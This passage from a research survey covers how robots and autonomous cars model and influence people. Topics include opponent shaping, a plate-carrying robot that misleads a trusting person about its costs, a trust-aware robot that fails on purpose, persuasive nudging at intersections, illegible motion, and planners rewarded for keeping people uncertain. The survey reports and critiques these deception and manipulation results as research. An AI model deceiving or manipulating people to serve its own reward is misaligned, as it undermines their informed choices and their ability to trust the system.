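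In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this strategy never appeared in the recordings, although parts of it did. For example, players sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter.

A second experiment added a latent strategy, which is a learned summary of what the person was doing. An encoder computed this summary from the last four states and was trained to predict the person's next action. The agent used the summary to decide when it still needed to influence the person. When tomato soup was worth double, the agent blocked its partner's way to the onions, then went back to cooking once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes.

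This version did better with the same ten people than an adapted version of LILI. It also did better than an agent that received the same history but didn't learn a separate summary of the partner's strategy.

The researchers then paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. All the agents scored about the same. This suggests that the advantage with real people came from changing what they did rather than from cooking better. Hong and colleagues also report that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence of influence, since a team has to fill a pot and wait for it to cook before it can deliver anything.

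### Shaping another learner's updates

Research on *opponent shaping* has a similar aim but usually concerns software agents that learn from each other. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, two learners have policy parameters x and y. The first maximises V₁(x, y + Δy), its return after the other's next learning step Δy, rather than its current return V₁(x, y). Because Δy depends on x, the first learner can calculate how changing its own policy would change what the other learns. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating when the other cooperates and defecting when it defects. But LOLA assumes that the other agent learns naively, and *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped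 itself. LOLA also looks only one update ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a model-free successor, M-FOS, avoids this limit and doesn't need to know the other's learning rule, because it treats influence over the other's learning as a separate, longer-term learning problem. A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, changes one term in a standard reinforcement learning formula and, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), works with continuous actions and more than two agents. The model-free approach is more relevant to robots because a car, for example, can't differentiate through a driver's learning.

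### What the robot needs instead of a reward function

A robot that learns without the person's reward function needs a lot of data. At two merges a day, a car would need about 20 years to collect the 15,000 interactions in the tag study. A fleet could share its experience, but it would be learning from many drivers with different response rules. Training first on simulated people, as in the block-matching study, is quicker, but the designer has to guess how people respond. RILI matched only one participant less often than LILI did, and that participant had used a pattern with RILI that was missing from its simulated training.

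These methods also need the partner's strategy to change in a regular way. Xie and colleagues tested this in the circle-chasing game. When the target reacted only to the last interaction, LILI scored −0.72 and soft actor-critic scored about −5.2. When the target reacted to the last five interactions, LILI's score fell to −1.74, even though its encoder received all five. With eleven, it fell to −4.49, little better than having no model. Random variation as large as the target's average step lowered LILI's score only to −1.72.

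Even when the predictions are good, z may not represent what the designer thinks it does. In LILI, the training objective favours anything that helps predict the robot's states and rewards. Suppose the car merges gently in fog, and one foggy morning is often followed by another. Drivers go slowly in fog, so the encoder could learn that a gentle merge today leads to slow drivers tomorrow. A designer might call this "trust", although the pattern would mostly be due to the weather. A car that learns online can merge gently on clear days to test whether the merge itself has an effect, while one that learns from recordings needs them to already include gentle merges on clear days.

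Recent research has partly returned to hand-built models. Ghose and colleagues' 2026 planner starts from a given list of goals. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), z is a set of weights on making progress and avoiding collisions, which puts the driver's reward back into the model. A second, slower variable describes whether the driver sees the robot car as assertive or defensive. The designers specify how that perception affects z, so the car doesn't have to learn it over thousands of merges, and the planner needs only about 0.11 seconds per step.

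BAIT's experiments didn't include LILI, RILI or offline reinforcement learning, so they don't show that it makes learned strategies obsolete. Naming the hidden variables also doesn't prove that they describe real drivers. The researchers couldn't observe what their 30 participants thought of the car, so they estimated it from the recorded driving and checked BAIT's inferences against those estimates. The estimates rely on the same assumed links between perception, strategy and driving that BAIT uses, so close agreement shows that the method is consistent with its own model but is much weaker evidence of what the drivers believed.

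## How does a robot shape what a person believes or learns?

The BAIT controller tracks what a driver believes about the robot car. In the methods described so far, the car mostly tries to learn about the driver or to change what the driver does. It can also try to influence the driver's actions by changing what the driver believes.

The best-response model rules this out, because its driver already knows the car's whole plan. But if a driver is unsure of the car's reward parameters θ_R, every manoeuvre becomes evidence about them. Dragan models the driver as updating by Bayes' rule:

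b′(θ_R) ∝ b(θ_R) · P(a_R | θ_R),

where b is the driver's belief about θ_R before the car takes action a_R, and b′ is the belief afterwards. The driver expects the car to be noisily rational, which gives P(a_R | θ_R).

Suppose a driver thinks that 30% of robot cars are assertive, and that assertive cars edge over the line 80% of the time and cautious cars 20%. If a car edges over, the driver's probability that it is assertive rises to 63%. A cautious car can produce the same effect by edging over. But if the driver suspects this, and expects cautious cars to edge over as often as assertive ones, the probability stays at 30%. The effect of edging over therefore depends on how often the driver expects cautious cars to do it, which the car has to estimate.

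### Exploiting a person's trust

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that knows both its own reward function and the person's, while the person knows only their own. A *trusting* person assumes the robot acts as if everyone already knew its objective. A robot that acted this way would have no reason to choose an action for the impression it makes.

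In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two trips. On each trip, one of them can carry up to two plates. At the end, each scores 1 for every plate on the table, whoever brought it, and loses θu² for each trip on which they carried u plates. An honest robot, whose θ is θ_R, brings two plates if 2 − 4θ_R is more than 1 − θ_R, that is, when θ_R is below 1/3, and one plate if θ_R is between 1/3 and 1.

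This robot's θ_R is 0.2, so an honest robot would carry two plates on both trips. The researchers assume that the robot does the carrying when both sides would find two plates worthwhile. The robot then scores 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the person scores 4 for doing nothing. If the robot brings only one plate on the first trip, the trusting person concludes that θ_R is at least 1/3 and carries two plates on the second. The robot then scores 2.8, and the person, whose own θ is 0.25, scores 2. Compared with the honest case, the robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

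The robot's planner solves an MDP whose state includes the person's belief as well as the number of plates, so the robot can change that belief if doing so increases its reward. This can lead it to mislead the person even though it was not rewarded for misleading anyone.

A suspicious person knows that the robot plans around their beliefs. They can work out that the robot benefits from the trick whenever 3 − θ_R is more than 4 − 8θ_R, so when they see it carry a single plate, they can conclude only that θ_R is between 1/7 and 1. Whether this protects them depends on their prior. If they first thought that every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their average estimate becomes 4/7, which is still above 1/3, so they carry the plates anyway. If they first thought that θ_R was probably small, seeing one plate carried doesn't raise their estimate above 1/3. The robot then gains nothing by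 pretending, so it carries all four plates.

The second prior doesn't help a trusting person, who believes that a robot with θ_R below 1/3 would never bring just one plate. Seeing one plate rules out all those values, however likely the person thought they were before. A person who allowed for occasional mistakes by the robot would be harder to fool.

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a case in which this kind of planning helped both sides. A robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal, and each wanted to save effort. The robot began by pulling the table away from the goal, so the person inferred that it cared a lot about effort and took over. Both ended up with lower costs than when the robot ignored the person's learning. However, the person initially estimated the robot's dislike of effort at about 0.1, when the true value was about 5. Raising that estimate corrected a mistake,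 at least at first, so the simulation is weak evidence that deception can benefit the person deceived. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away was wasted effort, and simpler robots could do better.

In a user study, ten people balanced a simulated pole with a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other briefly unbalanced the pole at the start, following a script based on the trusting model, to get people more involved. People spent more time using the controls with this second robot (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05). Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright was 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the first robot and 3.45 for the second. They felt they understood the two robots' aims about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38).

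The ratings are good evidence that the robot misled people about its goal. The extra effort is harder to interpret, because an unbalanced pole needs more correction whatever the person thinks of the robot. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the approach in rehabilitation, where robots often help patients too much. But misleading a patient raises questions about manipulation that a pole-balancing study can't answer.

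### Making the robot's goal obvious

The same model of how people draw conclusions can help a robot communicate honestly. Motion is *legible* if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, contrast this with *predictable* motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal:

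- Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion so far).
- Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal).

Predictability and legibility can conflict. In an example from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring targets. A straight reach is efficient and therefore predictable, but it doesn't show the arm's target early on. A reach that curves away from the wrong target is less efficient but more legible. The paper's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true target over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part. In experiments that Dragan summarises, people identified an arm's target faster when the arm exaggerated its motion in this way.

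Goyal and colleagues use a standard model of the observer, in which the probability of a goal is proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C is the cost of reaching that goal by the observed motion and λ represents inattention. Suppose C is 0.2 higher for the left-hand bottle than for the right-hand one when the motion starts straight, and 1.7 higher when it starts with a curve. With λ = 1, the observer thinks the right-hand bottle is 55% likely after the straight start and 85% likely after the curved one. With λ = 5, a distracted observer thinks it is only 58% likely even after the curved start.

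The designer also has to decide what the robot's motion should make obvious. Goyal and colleagues tested five versions of a robot's controller by having 45 people repeatedly pass the robot in a hallway two metres wide. People changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, which was already fairly clear because the hallway had only two ends. Two versions that adapted their passing side to the person's movements were rated most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.05 for a version with a fixed side and 4.62 for the destination version. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly but didn't consistently improve their ratings.

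It is less clear that people walked more smoothly because they understood the robot better. In the first study, the researchers asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, and the answers didn't differ significantly between versions. One of the adaptive versions also chose the side it predicted the person was less likely to take, so some of the improvement may have come from the robot keeping out of the way.

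Legibility can apply to more than a destination. Dragan describes plans in which the robot takes a less efficient first step to make the remaining steps easy to guess, and people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a person steer. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its motion reveals what it believes the person's goal is and how confident it is. This connects the two kinds of belief, since the person can see what the robot has inferred about them and correct it.

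A robot can also use the observer model to hide its goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the model to plan both legible and illegible motion in front of several observers. Legible motion is honest because its objective rewards the robot for revealing the truth. Dragan would prefer such communication to emerge from the robot's ordinary task reward. The plate-carrying robot shows the risk, because its communication emerged this way and was misleading.

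### Teaching people what a car values

A passenger who knows where a car is going may still not know whether it will speed up to merge ahead of another car or brake and merge behind. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for teaching people how a car trades efficiency against safety, so that they can predict its behaviour in new situations. Without changing how the car drives, the method chooses which examples of its driving to show, from 21,216 simulated situations, so that a viewer will give the highest probability to the car's true reward parameters. An empty road makes a poor example because assertive and cautious cars drive along it in much the same way.

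A perfect reasoner could rule out every incorrect set of parameters from just one example, because Huang and colleagues' algorithm found a situation in which each incorrect set would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried five models of an imperfect viewer. In some, the viewer rules out parameters that fit badly, and in others the viewer only considers them less likely. The models also differ in how the viewer judges whether two paths are alike.

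The researchers analysed results from 161 people, who watched examples chosen for the perfect reasoner or for one of the imperfect viewers. In six new situations, each person then picked which of four paths best matched the car's style. The most successful model assumed that people rule out a set of parameters only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Examples chosen with this model taught people significantly better than those chosen for the perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), though the comparison favours this model because the researchers had already picked it as the best of the five. Its examples didn't teach people significantly better than eight situations picked at random (p = 0.23).

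People who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When tested on merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers then added examples until viewers had seen every type of manoeuvre, and the expanded set did beat random examples (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

The viewer models assume that people infer a trade-off and apply it to new situations. These errors suggest that people also learn simpler rules, such as "this car cuts in". A car could therefore give people false expectations even if it showed them only genuine examples of its driving.

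### Trust as a hidden state

People also form beliefs about whether a robot can do a task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models this trust as a hidden state in a POMDP. The robot both estimates the person's trust and changes it. In the paper's task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object themselves. The team scores 1 for each bottle the robot moves safely, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot fails, the scores are 0, −4 and −9 respectively. An object that the person moves scores 0.

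In the model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, and the person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Trust matters most for the glass. If the person gives the robot a 70% chance of succeeding with the glass, letting it try is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6, and they let it try 35% of the time. At 90%, letting it try is worth 1.8, and they do so 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same increase in confidence raises that rate only from 67% to 71%.

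Chen and colleagues learned how trust changes using ratings from 222 people, who scored their trust in the robot from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and people with more trust lost more of it after a failure. The evidence that trust predicts when people step in was weaker. Adding trust to the model improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −156.4 to −153.4, even though this added at least three parameters.

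The trust-aware robot computed a policy of moving the bottles first, which people would let it do anyway, and leaving the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in person, using a robot that never failed, the trust-aware robot's teams scored significantly higher in both settings. People stepped in to move the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person than with the other robot.

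Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes have a larger effect on trust, which would have helped the robot that started with the glass catch up. The experiments are good evidence for starting with low-risk objects but weaker evidence for estimating each person's trust, because a robot with a fixed "bottles first" rule would probably have done as well.

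The robot may also do better if the person trusts it less. The researchers computed a policy for a robot that has a 90% chance of dropping the glass and can fail on purpose with any object. It reaches for the can first to test the person's response. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot goes for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The researchers had lowered the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so the team lost little when the robot failed on purpose. They didn't test deliberate failure on people.

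This robot warns the person accurately about the glass by misleading them about the bottles. It has to mislead them because the model represents trust as a single number, which can't describe someone who trusts the robot with bottles but not with glasses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust may need several dimensions. They also assume that people, like the trusting person in the plate example, don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who realised that the robot had dropped a bottle deliberately might stop treating its failures as evidence of what it can do.

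The effect of low trust is another modelling choice. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes one model in which people ignore advice from a robot they don't trust, and another in which they do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot could steer distrustful people towards one option by recommending the opposite, but only under the second model.

### Committing to a signal in advance

Suspicious people discount a robot's signal when the robot is free to send whatever signal serves its goal. The robot can instead announce in advance how its signals will depend on the facts, and then keep to that rule. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) apply it to cars at intersections in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, and introduce the idea with a standard example about a prosecutor and a judge.

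The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, and both sides know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor commits to an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30%. But the prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt, and can get more of them with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people receive a guilty report. A defendant with a guilty report is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge is willing to convict, and the conviction rate rises from 30% to 60%.

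The report changes the judge's verdicts even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. But the verdicts are no more accurate than acquitting everyone, which would also be right in 70 cases out of 100.

In the intersection game, the car is the prosecutor and the human driver is the judge. The car privately intends either to go or to stop, and it can nudge forward as a signal. The driver can drive recklessly or proceed only if the way is clear:

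| Driver's choice | Driver's payoff if the car goes | Driver's payoff if the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Drive recklessly | −r | 1 |
| Drive if clear | 0 | −1 |

The car does better in either case if the driver is careful. Comparing the two rows shows that the driver prefers to be careful once the probability that the car will go reaches 2/(2 + r), which is 0.5 when the crash cost r is 2.

Peng and colleagues add a trust weight τ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the driver moves from their prior towards the full Bayesian answer:

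belief after the nudge = (1 − τ) × prior + τ × Bayesian posterior.

If the prior that the car will go is 0.3, even a nudge that the car makes only when it is going to go can raise the driver's belief to no more than 0.3 + 0.7τ. This reaches 0.5 only if τ is at least 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The researchers prove a general theorem about this minimum level of trust. For the intersection game with prior q, it gives

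τ_min = [2(1 − q) − rq] / [(1 − q)(r + 2)],

which is 0.8/2.8 with these numbers. If the driver's trust is lower than this, no signalling rule can change what they do. The threshold is lower when a crash is worse or when the driver already expects more cars to go.

With more trust than the minimum, the car can sometimes nudge when it intends to stop and still be persuasive. Applying the researchers' formulas to r = 2 and a prior of 0.3 gives:

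| Driver's trust τ | How often the car nudges when it will stop | Encounters in which the driver is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 38% |
| 0.29 | 0% | 30% |

The rule in the first row has the same numbers as the prosecutor's scheme. Peng and colleagues present it as a transparent alternative to a car that keeps drivers cautious by being unpredictable. The rule is transparent, but it has a similar drawback to the prosecutor's scheme, because all of the benefit goes to the car. Under the model's payoffs, a fully trusting driver averages 0.1 per encounter, the same as with no signals. The driver would average 0.7 if the car nudged only when it was going to go.

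An hour-long simulation tested the method with eight robot cars and eight simulated drivers, using r = 3, a prior of 0.2 and τ = 0.6. Cars that never signalled always gave way, so they got stuck. Cars programmed to assume full trust made nudges too short to persuade the drivers, went ahead anyway and crashed in 20.3% of encounters. Cars given the drivers' true trust levels had no collisions, and 38% of encounters ended with a careful driver.

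Those crashes exaggerate the danger of misjudging trust, since a real car would check whether the driver had yielded before going. The result for the trust-aware cars is also fragile, because their nudge makes the driver exactly indifferent, and a noisily rational driver at that point would be reckless half the time. If the cars went ahead without checking, as they did in the full-trust version, about 10% of encounters would end in a crash. The method also assumes that drivers know the announced rule, that the car knows each driver's trust, and that this trust never changes. It has not yet been tested with human drivers.

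### Steering how a person learns

In all of these methods, the designer decides in advance what form people's updating takes. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, try to learn the updating rule from data. They consider a person who is getting used to a robot arm and has an internal model θ_H of how it responds, such as how much it lags. This model changes with experience:

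next θ_H = f(initial θ_H, everything the person has seen and done).

A person's learning can be modelled as a dynamical system, like the motion of a car, and the robot can steer it by changing what the person sees.

Nobody can observe θ_H, so Tian and colleagues record people using an unfamiliar robot and find the f that makes their actions most probable, assuming that people are noisily rational given their current understanding. This would generally require solving a new planning problem for every moment of every recording, so they treat the robot's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's best action. They represent f with a transformer, a neural network that handles sequences. The robot then plans in an MDP that includes θ_H in the state, as the plate-carrying robot did with the person's belief, but here the reward favours bringing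 θ_H closer to the truth while changing the person's commands as little as possible.

In the user study, people guided a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers had programmed the arm to respond with a bias in one direction. They fitted f to data from 12 people and tested the method on ten others. Each of the ten used two arms with biases in different directions, one that taught them and one that didn't. The teaching arm's motion was an equal mix of the person's command and its own.

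At first, the teaching arm exaggerated its bias, which made the bias easier to notice and correct for. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with teaching than without it (p = 0.001), but their ratings of their own performance (p = 0.689) and of how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299) did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference, with each attempt lasting about a minute.

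The researchers measured performance while the arm was still mixing in its own actions, so the study doesn't show that people would control it better on their own afterwards. The study also didn't test an arm that followed a simple script to exaggerate its bias, which might have taught people as well as an arm with a learned model of them.

In simulation, the same method also changed what people wanted. A simulated person steered an arm to put an object in one of three trays, unaware that only one had enough room. The robot knew which one. Its reward covered the task and minimal interference, with no added term for changing the person's mind. Because it predicted that the person's goal could change, it pushed harder at the start, and the person switched to the better tray and needed less help later. A robot that treated the goal as fixed eventually gave up and followed the person's commands.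 Tian and colleagues assume that the robot knows which goal is better. If it were wrong about the trays, it would lead the person to the wrong one.

The learned f is an average over the 12 people who supplied the data, so it may fit a particular person badly. It also depends on the assumption that people act almost optimally given what they believe. Someone who fully understands the arm may still steer badly because they look only a moment ahead. The network would infer a mistaken θ_H from their steering, and the robot would try to correct a misunderstanding they don't have.

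## What happens to influence when people adapt over repeated encounters?

People also learn about robots that aren't designed to teach them anything. A commuter who meets the same kind of autonomous car every morning learns how it merges, when it yields and which lane it leaves open. If the car's planner still predicts the reaction the commuter had on the first morning, the car's influence may fade.

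### Drivers who stop yielding

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this influence fades, using a car that ran the leader-follower planner. The car treated each encounter as a new game and earned reward for slowing the human driver. Participants scored points for moving forward, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so yielding to the car usually left them with fewer points.

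Each participant met the autonomous car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far each got in a fixed time. These drivers first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, so that later gains wouldn't just reflect better control of the simulator.

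Online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first (p < 0.001). This held on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers got significantly further by the end in all three settings.

Two groups using very different controls changed in the same direction, which makes the fading of the car's influence hard to dismiss. The cause is less certain because no participant drove beside a car with a different planner. Participants may have learned how this car behaves, or they may have grown bolder in a simulator where a crash loses them only points.

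Sagheb and colleagues attribute the decline in influence to the static human model, which predicts the same response every time. But the leader-follower planner also assumes that the driver knows the car's whole plan. By the twelfth encounter drivers probably knew more of it, yet they yielded less. So the model may also have been wrong about how an informed driver would respond. It may, for example, have left out a way around the car that people found with practice.

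Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, saw people learn to exploit a car that always backed down. In their online game, a person and an autonomous car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends 20 times. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The cautious car reversed to let people through if they drove onto the bridge out of turn.

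Of the 18 people who played against this car, 16 took its right of way at least once, and all 16 did it again. One said, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests." In this group, 32% described their own driving as fair, while 91% described the car's driving as fair.

Something similar may happen on real roads. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 recorded cases of human drivers cutting in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 of them cutting in front of other human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers. The difference remained when they compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour.

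Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car than in front of human drivers (9.1% against 14.4%), so those drivers weren't simply more reckless around it. They were also typically going 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 when they cut in front of a human driver. Someone who is pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap, which may explain part of the difference. The recordings are consistent with people learning to exploit cautious cars, but they can't show that learning because they don't follow the same drivers across encounters.

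### A response rule that can change

The 2025 framework of Sagheb and colleagues replaces the static human model with a dynamic one. It has three parts:

a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The first line gives the person's action in state s under their latent strategy z, such as aggressive or defensive driving. The second gives the short-term dynamics, in which z changes in reaction to the robot according to a response rule φ. For example, φ might make a driver defensive when the robot car merges and aggressive otherwise. A static model has only these two lines and keeps φ fixed. The third line adds long-term dynamics, which let φ change, so a driver whom the car has cut off many times may start to speed up when it merges.

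The robot now plans with an *augmented state*, (s, z, φ), which combines the scene s with the person's two hidden variables, z and φ. It can see s and the person's last action but has to infer z and φ, so the problem is a MOMDP. If a driver closes the gap after a merge, the robot shifts its belief about z towards "aggressive" and its belief about φ towards rules under which merging provokes aggression. Both beliefs then affect its choice at the next encounter.

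The robot's reward still depends only on s, so it includes no bonus for keeping a driver defensive. A defensive driver is valuable only because of how they will behave later, and the robot accounts for this only if its planning horizon reaches those later encounters.

The equations don't specify g_s or g_l, so a designer has to write them down or learn them from data, and the quality of the plan depends on both. The long-term dynamics g_l are also fixed. A driver who adapts slowly at first and faster after talking to colleagues about the car would violate this assumption, unless φ also included their rate of adaptation. The dynamic model therefore allows people to change over time but still assumes that the way they adapt stays the same.

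### Merging in front of the same driver again

In the earlier hypothetical merge, a driver with β = 1 yields 98% of the time, because yielding is worth 4 more to them than holding speed. The car scores 3 if it merges and the driver yields, −10 if it merges and the driver doesn't, and 0 if it waits.

Now suppose the two meet every day, and the driver gets tired of giving way. Each merge lowers the driver's reward gap, the extra value of yielding, by 0.5. Each day the car waits, the gap recovers by 0.5, up to its original 4. Here z is the driver's readiness to yield on a given day, and the gap plays the part of φ because it sets how a merge affects that readiness. If the car merges every day, its prospects worsen slowly and then quickly:

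| Merge in a row | Driver's reward gap | Chance that the driver yields | Expected reward for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 98% | 2.77 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 95% | 2.38 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 88% | 1.45 |
| 6th | 1.5 | 82% | 0.63 |
| 7th | 1.0 | 73% | −0.50 |
| 8th | 0.5 | 62% | −1.91 |

A static planner treats the gap as fixed at 4, so it keeps merging. Its expected total gain is 11.9 after the first six merges, but all of that is gone by the eleventh.

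A planner that tracks the gap but looks only one round ahead merges six times and then stops, because a seventh merge would lose 0.50. It waits a round, the gap recovers to 1.5, and it merges again, gaining 0.63. From then on it alternates between waiting and merging, and averages about 0.31 a round. Its model of the driver is accurate at every step. It does badly because it considers only the current round's reward, so it uses up the driver's patience and never waits long enough for it to recover fully.

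A planner that looks further ahead also alternates, but from the start. It merges when the gap is 4, waits while the gap recovers from 3.5, and merges again, for an average of about 1.38. Each day it waits, it forgoes a merge worth 2.62. If it is given the number of encounters in advance, it should merge at each of the last four, since it will have no later chance to benefit from the driver's goodwill.

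The car in this example is given the driver's adaptation rule. A real car would have to infer it, and the evidence comes late. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the driver adapting in this way and to the gap staying at 4 permanently. If the driver yields to six merges in a row, the probability that the driver isn't adapting rises only to 60%, although the next merge against an adapting driver would already have a negative expected payoff. If the driver yields to five merges and then holds speed at the sixth, the probability of adaptation jumps to 89%. The most informative observation is therefore a failed merge, which the car is designed to avoid.

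### Testing the framework on simulated people

With z and φ both hidden, the car's plan can't be worked out by hand, so Sagheb and colleagues used POMCPOW, a solver that searches by simulation. The solver draws many guesses at the hidden variables from the car's belief, simulates different actions for each guess, and adds up the car's reward. It spends more of the search on actions that have scored well so far. The car takes the best first action, observes the person, and searches again.

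The researchers call such solutions near-exact, but the search falls far short of covering every possible future. Their first simulation had 100 encounters of 120 time steps each, or 12,000 steps in all.

In that simulation, a car tried to slow a driver on a highway. The driver began as a follower in the leader-follower game. If the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver started to act as the leader and expected the car to give way. After a crash, the driver went back to following. The car using the unified framework slowed the driver more, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than one using the static leader-follower model (p < 0.001 for all three).

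The unified car treated φ as a choice between leading and following, which is how the researchers had built the driver. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when people adapt as its designer expects. Planning over φ can also be dangerous. A crash makes this driver easier to influence afterwards, so a planner that looks far enough ahead could choose to crash if the collision penalty were too small. That didn't happen here, since the unified car crashed less often than the other.

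A second set of simulations compared the unified framework with a learned latent-strategy method in three tasks: chasing someone around a circle, passing a car, and reaching for the same object as a partner. Each of 50 simulated people had 100 encounters with the robot and sometimes changed the rule behind their choices. The robot using the unified framework influenced them more often in all three tasks (p < 0.001). When a rule changed, the learned method had to relearn the person's pattern.

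Neither comparison isolates the effect of the long-term dynamics, because the robots differed in their whole planning method as well as in whether φ could change. Running the unified planner with φ held fixed would have shown how much of the advantage came from modelling adaptation.

### Keeping people guessing

When the full problem is too hard to solve, a designer can simplify it. The *One-Step* method works like QMDP but assumes that the robot will learn everything hidden one step later, so the robot considers one change in belief before the uncertainty disappears. Sagheb and colleagues applied it with φ standing for the person's belief about the robot's reward function. The robot maximises

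λ · H(person's next belief about the robot's reward) + total task reward,

where H is entropy and λ sets how much the robot values the person's uncertainty. The information-gathering car of Sadigh and colleagues earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. This robot earns reward for increasing the person's uncertainty about *it*.

The full MOMDP contains no such bonus, whereas One-Step assumes that confusion helps. A robot that solved the full MOMDP exactly would confuse people only when doing so increased its task reward, and would be clear with them when that worked better.

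An experiment compared a leader-follower drone with a One-Step drone by having 11 people carry blocks across a room while a drone flew across their path. The drone's goal was to cross first, but it had to reverse if the person kept walking. The leader-follower drone always gave way once the person came within a certain distance. The One-Step drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Each person encountered each drone 25 times, and the One-Step drone spent significantly less time in reverse (p < 0.001).

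Sagheb and colleagues reported this same experiment in 2022 under the method name "Belief Entropy", so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The statistical test has 327 degrees of freedom, although 11 people with 25 encounters each give only 275 pairs. The test also treats repeated crossings by one person as independent, which makes the p-value too small.

The study doesn't clearly show fading influence either. The leader-follower drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). It is also unclear whether uncertainty made people yield. A drone that sometimes holds out until the last moment will reverse less on those occasions even if people walk as they did before. A third drone that always held out, and so was assertive but easy to predict, would have helped separate the two explanations.

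The 2022 paper's simulations included five kinds of driver, two of which imitated real participants from the decay study in either their first four or their last four highway encounters. The car that kept drivers unsure of its aims slowed all five kinds more than the leader-follower car did. However, the two imitations can't keep adapting as people do, so they provide little evidence of how long the advantage would last.

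By contrast, *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* studies repeated games in which the follower responds to how often the leader has taken each action so far. The more random the leader's strategy, the longer the follower may take to estimate it. The paper proves that the leader's resulting loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k over k encounters, and disappears after one encounter if the leader always takes the same action.

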